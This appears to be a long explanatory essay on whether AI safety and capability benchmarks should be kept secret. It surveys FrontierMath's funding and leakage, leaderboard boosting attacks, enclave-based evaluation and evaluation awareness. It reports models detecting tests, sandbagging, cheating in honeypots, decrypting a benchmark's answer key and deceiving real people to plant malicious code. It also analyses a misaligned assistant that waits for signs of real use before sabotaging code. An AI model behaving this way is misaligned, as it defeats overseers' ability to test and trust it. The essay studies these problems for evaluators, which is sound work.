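The argument that people prepare more evenly when they don't know what will be tested goes back at least to 1830, when Jeremy Bentham wrote that civil service exams should conceal which parts of the field they would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote Bentham in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* and examine when the argument holds. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier.

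If the employer announces simple rates of pay for the two tasks, a worker can concentrate on the easier one. No menu of contracts with simple announced rates gets both types of worker to do some of each task. The employer can instead toss a coin to decide which task pays more and hide the result until the worker has chosen what to do. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both as insurance, but one who doesn't mind risk will do only the easier task and accept being paid badly half the time.

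The employer has to pay people more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues find that announced rates are better if the worker has no private preference, barely minds risk, or does work where balanced effort isn't very important. Hidden weights work well when the preference is slight, because a little risk is then enough to even out the effort.

The kitchen developer did not dislike risk. It divided its time because the first days on each topic helped the most. If every day had helped equally, five days would have raised a pass rate from 40% to 65%, and ten days would have raised it to 90%. Dividing the time would then have guaranteed a score of 65%. Spending it all on frying would have given an equal chance of 90% or 40%, which also averages 65%, so only a developer who disliked risk would have had a reason to divide its time.

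Some scoring rules make developers prefer risk. If a model in the original table needs 85% to be released, a developer who spends five days on each topic will score 80% and fail, whereas one who gambles on frying has an even chance of passing. If the pass mark is 75%, dividing the time guarantees a pass. A leaderboard on which only first place matters could also encourage gambling. That would weaken the case for secrecy, as it did with Leitner and Williams's risk-loving banks. An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing several topics at once, though that also reveals more of the list.

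### Keeping a promise to be random

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, found another difficulty. One of their examples can be pictured as a university that wants applicants with a true score of at least 50. Raising a score by one point takes effort worth a third of the value of a place. If the university sets the bar at 50, applicants on 48 and 49 will raise their scores to get in. It can keep them out by setting the bar at 52, but then qualified applicants on 50 and 51 have to raise their scores too.

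Suppose the university uses a lottery instead, in which each extra point raises the chance of admission by 25 percentage points, up to 100%. An extra point then costs more than the added chance is worth, so nobody pays for one. But once the university has the true scores, it would do better to abandon the lottery and admit everyone with 50 or more. If applicants expect this, they will start paying for points again.

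An evaluator who promises to draw tasks from a broad list could face the same temptation. Once the developer has trained broadly, the promise has served its purpose, and the evaluator may prefer to use only the few tasks that are cheapest to grade. This is less of a problem for Ederer and colleagues, whose hidden weights work in much the same way when the employer can't commit in advance to a coin toss. Still, an AI developer who sees the evaluator use the same few tasks every time will eventually stop preparing for the others.

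### Wrong guesses about the rules

Secrecy can also lead people to prepare for the wrong thing. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that hides how it assesses loan applications. Applicants try to work out the rule and change their finances just enough to pass. Because they aim just past the cutoff, a small mistake about where it lies can get many creditworthy people rejected. The paper calls the extra error caused by secrecy the "price of opacity". It was sometimes large in the experiments, although in other cases secrecy reduced the bank's error.

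Secrecy can do more harm when decisions are repeated. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes several times as many mistakes as it would if it revealed the rule, and the multiple can grow with the length of people's memories. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) also finds an advantage in openness when the decision-maker picks a rule at random and reveals which one it picked. Its explanation is that the decision-maker and the people it judges partly want the same thing.

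These results concern people who change how they look on paper, whereas the developer in *Strategic Evaluation* gets better at the tasks it trains for. The results are therefore a stronger argument against hiding the standard for a good answer than against hiding the topics. If a developer doesn't know whether a grader will accept general information about medicines, it may train its model to refuse all questions about them, which would make the model less useful without making anyone safer.

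### When the developer guesses narrowly, or not at all

The case for hiding the test distribution depends on the developer having a broad and fairly accurate idea of what it might contain. If the developer correctly guesses that the kitchen test is about frying, it will train for frying and score 90%, just as if the evaluator had announced the topic. A rival that was unsure and divided its training among topics would score only 80%, although its model would be much safer for real cooks. A secret but narrow test ranks the lucky guesser above the developer that did what the evaluator wanted. Secrecy can lead developers to train more broadly, but the evaluator needs a broad test to find out which of them did.

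A developer may also underestimate the evaluator. If it thinks the evaluator knows only about frying, it will neglect baking even when the hidden list is full of baking questions. It will discover its mistake when the model fails, which is mainly useful if the evaluator can delay the release. In Truong and colleagues' best case, the developer is well informed and believes that the evaluator is too. An evaluator with a reputation for unimaginative tests would get little benefit from hiding them. MLCommons can't use this kind of uncertainty to encourage work on hazards outside AILuminate, because it publishes the 12 categories that the test covers.

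Truong and colleagues recommend private benchmarks particularly for fields with many unknown dangers, such as AI safety. The argument works for dangers that the developer knows about and the evaluator doesn't. If neither has thought of a danger, the developer assigns it zero probability and has no reason to prepare for it. Suppose such dangers make up 10% of social relevance. Then the total variation distance is at least 0.1, and the original formula can't guarantee a regret below 0.4B, however sensible the developer is about everything else. Broad training might still help if the model learns something that carries over to the unknown danger, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

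If social relevance means only how often a task comes up, the regret also barely reflects rare disasters, even ones everyone knows about. A catastrophic request that makes up one in a million requests adds at most a millionth of B to the regret, so a developer could ignore it and still look almost perfect. The evaluator could give more weight to dangerous tasks, but the developer would then have to guess those weights as well.

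## How long can a test stay secret once it is used?

In the repeated game of Truong and colleagues, the developer learned about the hidden list because the evaluator revealed some of its tasks after every round. Real evaluators rarely publish hidden items, but they still lose secrecy because they have to send the prompts to the model, have people write and check them, and get someone to pay for the work. Readers can also infer a little about the items from every published score.

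The chance that a test has leaked grows with each use. If each use has a 5% chance of exposing the test to a developer, it is more likely than not to have leaked after 14 uses. If the chance is 1%, that takes 69 uses. These percentages are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The chance that a particular company has seen the test depends mostly on how often the evaluator has used it on that company's own models, since a record of the test in one company's server logs doesn't help its rivals unless the logs leak.

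### Prompts on the developer's servers

The basic difficulty is what Bucknall and colleagues call a "mutual privacy problem", in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. In an ordinary test, the evaluator needs to use the model, but the owner guards its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The owner needs the test prompts to run the model on them, but the evaluator wants to keep them secret.

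The usual safeguard is a contract that forbids the model's owner from logging the prompts. Isaac and colleagues say that such contracts and "zero-logging protocols" have long kept outside evaluators' prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues, several of whom also work at Google, warn that prompts could still end up in training data by accident. An evaluator can't easily tell who is right, because copying a prompt doesn't change it.

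If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can avoid the developer's servers. The research group Epoch AI did this to protect the problems in FrontierMath, its very difficult mathematics test. It tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of another company, Fireworks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model did equally well there on public benchmarks, but the service failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

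Epoch could not run GPT-5.2 Pro on its own computers because OpenAI does not release the model's weights. The programming interface kept timing out, so Epoch ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The test included 20 problems that Epoch was withholding from OpenAI, but Epoch had to send the text of all 20 to OpenAI's website to run it. In some earlier tests, the models could also search the web, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, so parts of a problem may have reached a search engine.

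### Writers and funders

The people who write a test know some of its items before any model is tested on them. Trask and colleagues say that AILuminate's suppliers worked under strict non-disclosure rules, and that MLCommons didn't share the prompts widely even within its own working groups. A writer who leaks usually exposes only a few items, but reviewers, graders and funders may have access to the whole test.

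OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has both the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch holds out. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's rivals are therefore tested on the same problems without having seen them. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. Epoch has acknowledged it should have been more open with them.

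The problems come in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* lists what OpenAI had by the time of that test, leaving out a few problems that were already public:

| Part of FrontierMath | Number of problems | What OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, main set | 237 | Problems and solutions |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Problems only |
| Tier 4, main set | 28 | Problems and solutions |
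| Tier 4, held out | 20 | Neither |

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer criticised the arrangement for the first three tiers, complaining of muddled messages about a held-out set whose problems OpenAI would still own and see. The complaint is reasonable, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians or use a stronger model to solve them. Withholding the answers would be pointless for most safety tests. Anyone can write a polite refusal to help with a violent crime, so only the prompt is worth hiding.

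Epoch protected the other problems mainly through a promise from OpenAI not to train models on them. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's side said this agreement was verbal, and one reader offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to put it in writing. A comment on another post, *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, pointed out that a developer could keep such a promise and still try several training methods, then choose the one that gives the best results on FrontierMath. The problems would then have shaped the model without entering its training data.

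### Did OpenAI's access help?

The held-out problems allow a partial check of whether having the solutions helped OpenAI's models. If it did, the models should do better on the main set than on the held-out one. The table combines three of Epoch's published results. The figures for GPT-5 Pro count problems it solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Tier | Main set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
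| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI didn't have, which is the opposite of what leaked solutions would produce. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems are somewhat easier. The three results aren't independent, because they involve the same 48 problems. On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the main set, but if access made no difference and the sets were equally hard, a gap at least that large would still occur about 20% of the time. For GPT-5.4 Pro's gap on Tier 4, the figure is about 7%.

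The check shows no sign of a large advantage, but it is too weak to rule out a modest one. With only 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers, the gap would have to be about 15 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. Models from Google and Anthropic, which never had the problems, could serve as a baseline. If they also did 30 points better on the held-out part of Tier 4, that gap would be due to difficulty, and one could subtract it from OpenAI's result. A true advantage of 10 points might then become visible, though probably only after pooling results from several models.

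### Learning from scores alone

A developer that can submit many models and see their scores can also learn about hidden test items without seeing them. Suppose a model should refuse half of a test's 1,000 prompts and answer the other half. A developer submits 100 versions of a model, each of which decides whether to refuse using an arbitrary rule based on the letters in the prompt. Each version is in effect equally likely to refuse or answer any given prompt, but it always treats the same prompt the same way.

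The versions score close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The developer reverses the rule of every version that scored below 50%, then builds a final model that follows the majority vote of all 100. Each rule now matches the right answers on these particular prompts slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With k versions and n prompts, the final model's expected score is about Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

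| Versions submitted | Final score on the hidden test | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 50% |

The final model contains no information about safety and does no better than chance on new prompts. In the earlier notation, this widens the gap between S and T without any stolen items. Blum and Hardt (2015) call this a boosting attack in *The Ladder* and propose a leaderboard that resists it. The leaderboard shows a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, only if the score beats the previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

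With a step of five points, the leaderboard would probably show the first coin-tossing version at 50%. There is about a 7% chance that any of the other 99 would score above 55%, so the developer would most likely see "50%" a hundred times and not know which rules to reverse.

The proof relies on counting the sequences of results the developer could receive. If the evaluator reports exact scores on 1,000 prompts, 100 submissions can produce about 10³⁰⁰ different sequences, and each could lead the developer to a different final model. With a five-point Ladder, the reported best score can only rise, and by at least five points each time, so there are about 10²² sequences. The fewer final models the feedback can lead to, the less likely it is that one of them suits the hidden prompts by chance.

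Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the displayed best score differs from the true score of the best model so far by at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

with high probability. For 12,000 prompts, this expression is 0.105 after 100 submissions and 0.116 after 10,000. A hundredfold increase in submissions thus makes the bound only about a tenth worse, whereas under exact scoring the boosting attack becomes roughly ten times as effective until it approaches a perfect score. The price is a coarse scale. A Ladder of this kind is no use for deciding whether a model fails 0.1% or 0.2% of the time, which is the sort of difference that matters for AILuminate's top grade.

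Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, describe a method that suits a test with a practice set. The evaluator compares a model's practice score with its hidden score and reveals the hidden one only if the two differ by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is three points, and a model fails 8% of the practice prompts and 9% of the hidden ones. The evaluator reports 8%, which the developer already knew. If another version fails 2% of the practice prompts and 9% of the hidden ones, the evaluator reports 9% with a little random noise added. The threshold also varies slightly at random, so the developer can't work out the hidden score by testing where the threshold lies.

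Only the second kind of answer uses up much of the hidden set. The number of hidden items required grows with the logarithm of the number of questions the developer asks, and roughly with the square root of the number of times the evaluator catches overfitting. The evaluator can therefore set a limit on those catches and retire the set when it is reached, which is better than guessing when the test has grown stale. But this method, like other comparisons of practice and hidden scores, doesn't detect training on home-made imitations of the test.

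Deliberate attacks of this kind seem to be rare. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred online competitions with repeated submissions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. If each company takes a test only a few times a year, scores probably leak less about it than servers or funders do. Scores leak more if a company can privately enter dozens of versions, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena.

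### A Gemini model in a sealed computer

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a double-blind pilot meant to stop the first kind of leak, through the developer's servers. AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on verifying and evaluating AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it.

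An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into a chip. The chip uses them to sign statements about itself, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. When the enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt its memory, and it destroys that key at the end. Trask and colleagues describe the test as follows:

1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree to a test, and one of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
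2. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects before sending anything secret.
3. If necessary, the two sides exchange dummy versions of the model or the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
4. The owner uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both in encrypted form, along with the code to run them.
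5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out sensitive passages, provided that those passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
6. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they have agreed on. Then it shuts down.

PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the uploads and approvals. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI used AILuminate prompts from the reserve that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. Singapore's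 institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The developer no longer had to promise not to look at the test, but the evaluators still had to trust the companies behind the enclave. An enclave protects its users from a dishonest cloud company as long as that company doesn't conspire with the chip's manufacturer. Here the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model, and Google's own services signed and checked the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google.

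They also describe two gaps in the code review. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's proprietary code or confirm that it used only approved functions, because running Gemini without any of that code would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy and compare fingerprints, because each build requires private signing keys. Google might therefore have been able to get the prompts if it was determined to. An accidental leak into training data, the more ordinary worry, seems much less likely than with a normal interface.

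The technical report contains no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. The pilot is a clear advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute ran the software on GPT-2, an old public model, with five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5% and say that the main obstacles now are legal agreements and code review. They have not yet tried the method on the largest models, which need many linked machines. The fingerprint also does not show that the public gets the same model that was tested.

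### Sending the model to a neutral tester

An older solution is for the developer to hand the model over. The American standards institute NIST launched a voluntary programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in its own closed environment. NIST (2026) says the programme started with three tests and results from one model, and that NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests.

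The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so none is a safety test. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that NIST will protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", an official category for sensitive material that isn't classified. It also warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, which is the same gap between T and D.

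This arrangement is much simpler than an enclave and keeps the items away from the developer altogether, but the developer has to trust NIST with its weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to protect a benchmark. AITE may therefore attract mainly universities, smaller companies and developers who publish their weights anyway. NIST also plans a public leaderboard, so developers who submit often will still learn something from their scores.

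### What a new set of items costs

When the other defences fail, the evaluator can rotate the test by replacing old questions with new ones. Suppose a kitchen test has leaked completely, and the model fails none of the old questions but 30% of new ones. If the evaluator replaces a random quarter of the questions before each test, the measured failure rate is 7.5% the first time, about 13% the second and 21% the fourth. Gradual rotation therefore takes a long time to undo a leak, even if nothing else goes wrong. Replacing every question at once gives the correct rate of 30% immediately, but requires four times as many new questions as the first partial change.

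FrontierMath gives a rough idea of what it costs to replace leaked problems. According to *some lessons from the openai frontiermath debacle*, Epoch paid mathematicians around $300 to $1,000 to contribute problems. If that was the rate for one problem, replacing 300 of them would cost $90,000 to $300,000 in fees, and replacing the 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers would cost $16,000 to $53,000. Checking the new problems would cost extra, but an evaluator who rushes them out may replace a leaked test with a faulty one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the test.

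Safety prompts are shorter and easier to write than research mathematics problems. MLCommons doesn't seem to have published a price per prompt, but if writing and checking one cost $5, a new set of 12,000 would cost $60,000, and a fresh set for each of the 15 systems in AILuminate's first published results would have cost $900,000. A smaller set is often enough, because only a claim that failures are very rare requires all 12,000. With a failure rate around 10%, 1,000 fresh prompts would give a standard error a little under one percentage point and cost $5,000 per system.

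These sums are small for the companies being tested. Bucknall and colleagues cite training costs in the tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, and a new FrontierMath would cost at most 3% as much as a $10 million training run. A non-profit evaluator would find the sums harder to afford, and a developer who offers to pay may expect the kind of access OpenAI got.

In Kerckhoffs's terms, these measures make a set of test items behave more like a key. An enclave lets the evaluator use the items without handing them over, a budget for repeated scores indicates when they are wearing out, and rotation replaces them. AI models could make replacement even easier by writing thousands of prompts overnight. But a developer can ask the same models for practice prompts, and the two batches will probably look much alike. If the evaluator in the kitchen example orders a new list every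 month from the same writers with the same brief, the developer will still know that most of the questions are about hot oil, even though it never knows exactly which ones are coming.

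## Does secrecy help if the model can tell it is being tested?

Even if a test never leaks, the model may recognise from its content that it is a test. New kitchen questions can have the same tidy wording as the old ones, and few real cooks would ask whether they should use their fingers while the fries are burning. Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can contain even more clues. The company in the scenario may have an obviously invented name, and the only interesting email in the inbox may be the one that would let the model blackmail someone.

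Recognisability is how easily a model can tell, from what it sees, that it is being tested. It matters less for tests of ability, because knowing that a problem is part of an exam doesn't usually help anyone solve it, though a model could still do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It matters most for tests of intentions and conduct, where the evaluator wants to know what a model chooses to do. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it works out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In the earlier notation, either reaction widens the gap between T and D.

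### How often models suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests the institute ran on new models before release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

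The 96% is hard to interpret without a figure for real use. If the model wondered about tests in 95% of its ordinary work too, its suspicion would hardly help it tell tests from ordinary work. A model can also consider the possibility that it is being tested and then reject it.

Anthropic used a stricter measure for the same model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the method from the company's system card, the report that comes with a new model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and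 32% for Opus 5.

This 43% is arguably more worrying than the 96% because it concerns what the model did, not just what it considered. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The audits underestimate how badly the model behaves in use if awareness of being tested made it behave better, and overestimate it if that awareness made the model careless.

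Many evaluators measure suspicion by counting how often a model mentions being in a test. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an intermediate version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less suspicious or just written down fewer of its suspicions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as only a lower bound on awareness.

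Researchers have therefore also looked inside models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with downloadable weights and found that all six represented evaluation and deployment differently at some layers. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

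Training can make a model more likely to suspect it is being tested, even if the developer never sees the hidden test items. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work by Apollo and OpenAI, the speaker said some of their alignment training had at least doubled o3's awareness of evaluations. In a longer training run on a bigger model, awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

### Suspecting a test and acting on it

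A model may write that it is in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. An experimenter can check whether the belief affects behaviour by changing what the model believes about its situation and seeing whether it acts differently.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested at OpenAI how telling an agent about an evaluation affects its behavior. They used long tasks in which the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions for a correct and an incorrect objective.

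All six models in the study did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, whereas the usual fear is that models do better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent that finds a locked folder might force its way in if it thinks the test is about persistence, but stop if it thinks the test is about respecting limits. A secret test can therefore make a model look worse than it is if the model guesses wrong about what the evaluator wants.

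In a smaller experiment, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot that tempted models to cheat on a task. Adding one sentence had a large effect. It told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

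*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line mentions behaviour, which strongly hints at the objective when the task offers an obvious chance to cheat.

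*Value Leakage* (2026) used a similar note in a study of how models' own values bias their answers, and the note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. The paper argues that the models can't have been assuming a test without the note, because then adding it would have changed nothing. This reasoning is sensible, but a model that faintly suspected a test could still react to having that confirmed.

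Another method is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave in honeypots. Its good behaviour there had depended partly on recognising the test. Outside evaluators usually can't run this check because it requires access to the model's internals.

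Other work has found much weaker effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and another in which recognising a test and acting on it varied independently. The effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, so counting remarks about being tested is a poor way to correct a safety score.

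A model's suspicions can also be wrong. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

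Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in AISI's follow-up tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of the evaluation.

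### A key beside the lock

A model that recognises a test may also be able to find the answers if it has internet access. The designers of BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure facts online, published its answers only in encrypted form. In March 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had detected that it was being tested, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records the case in a database of AI incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the model's first clue was the unusual structure of a question, and both the encryption method and the password were in publicly accessible code.

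Kerckhoffs's principle allows the encryption method to be public as long as the key stays secret, so the mistake was publishing the key. The encryption may still have been enough to stop anyone from collecting the answers as ordinary text and accidentally training a model on them. But it offered no protection against a model that looked for the key during the test.

If BrowseComp's designers had kept the key secret, the model would still have identified the test. That does limited harm to a test of finding facts, because the model still has to find them. In a test of conduct, identifying the test may be enough for the model to pass.

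### What a well-informed model can guess

Kerckhoffs's principle, applied to the model, sets a stricter standard than keeping the test items secret. The model should be unable to distinguish a test from real use even if its training data included the evaluator's papers and revealed which scenarios the evaluator favours, how it writes them and how often it runs them.

Total variation distance measures how far a test falls short of this. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in a test or in real use. Its best strategy is to guess "test" whenever what it sees is more common in tests, and it will then be right with probability

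½ + ½ × (total variation distance)

In the kitchen example, 50% of test questions but only 30% of real ones were about frying, and the distance was 0.2. A model that guessed "test" for every frying question and "real" for every other question would be right about 50% of the test questions and 70% of the real ones, or 60% overall. It could be right 90% of the time at a distance of 0.8, but only 50% of the time at a distance of zero.

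Long tasks are harder to disguise because the model can combine clues. If the model saw 20 independent questions from the same source and guessed "test" when at least eight were about frying, it would be right about 82% of the time. An agent that reads hundreds of files in one session has many more chances to notice something odd.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it arises at different rates in tests and in real use. If a test and a real situation look exactly the same to the model, it will behave the same way in both, apart from chance, whatever it believes. Igor Ivanov, who built a set of alignment tests called LURE, makes this point in an online discussion. He thinks it is acceptable for models to expect evaluations all the time, even in deployment, as long as they can't tell which situations are real. He also says he made his own tests indistinguishable from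 production data.

AISI has tried to get closer to this standard with software, built on the open-source testing tool Petri, that simulates realistic deployment environments. It is hard to know when the simulation is good enough, because even if an evaluator shows that one model failed to distinguish it from real deployment, a later model may succeed.

### A game against a strategic model

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory to work out what an evaluator could learn from a model that adapts to tests. They assume only that the model behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, as Volkswagen's software did, not that it has desires or consciousness.

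In their example, a company gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. An aligned assistant tries to write secure code. A misaligned one wants to put security flaws into the code it writes in real use. It gains nothing from the tests themselves, so it gains only if the company deploys it. The table shows how a misaligned assistant would do under four assumptions. The 1% in the last row is invented.

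| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all the tests | Flaws in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds flaws 1% of the time regardless | about 0.004% | 100 |
| Can always tell tests from real use | 100% | 10,000 |
| Can never tell | 37% | 10 |
| Sees a sure sign of real use 1% of the time | 100% | 100 |

The first row is the naive argument for testing, which assumes that the assistant doesn't adapt. If the company initially thought the assistant was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, a perfect record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. In the second row, the assistant adapts perfectly, and the company learns nothing about its intentions from the tests.

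The third row shows why tests are worth making indistinguishable from real use. The assistant has to choose one rate of sabotage for both, and its best choice is about one time in 1,000. A higher rate would probably get it caught, and a lower one would waste opportunities. The tests catch it 63% of the time, and even if they don't, it still has to behave well in 99.9% of real uses. This result assumes that the assistant gets no benefit from writing secure code. By the paper's formula, if secure code in real use were worth even a thousandth as much to it as a flaw, its best choice would be never to add a flaw.

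In the last row, the assistant can wait to add a flaw until it sees something that could only appear in real use, such as a payment confirmed by a real bank. Until then it writes secure code, so it passes every test, however many are run. On the paper's assumptions, if tests never contain a sure sign of either kind, waiting becomes the assistant's best policy once sure signs of real use appear in more than about one in 1,001 real uses. Adding tests lowers this threshold because it makes sabotage without a sure sign riskier.

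Obvious signs of a test can do less harm than obvious signs of real use. Suppose 99% of the tests contain obvious signs of being tests, but real use contains no signs of being real. An assistant that sees no sign will infer that it is probably in real use and add flaws, so it will also add them in about ten of the 1,000 tests. The essay *Deployment Awareness* similarly argues that recognising most tests, but not all, is less dangerous than it seems. An evaluator who only removes artificial details from the tests may therefore overlook the bigger problem of signs that reveal real use. Kovařík and colleagues mention another approach, which is to limit what the model can encounter in real use so that it matches the tests.

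They describe these models as illustrations and warn against taking the numbers too literally. The calculations also assume that the evaluator notices every flaw. If the assistant knows of a kind of flaw that no reviewer would notice, it can add one every time, even when it can't tell a test from real use. But nothing in the experiments suggests that current AI models follow an optimal strategy. The game describes a worst case, much like Shannon's assumption that the enemy knows the system.

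### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real use. OpenAI described "production evaluations" of this kind in December 2025 and gave a fuller account in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and removes identifying details. It then deletes the old model's reply, has the new model write another, and checks the new reply for bad behaviour.

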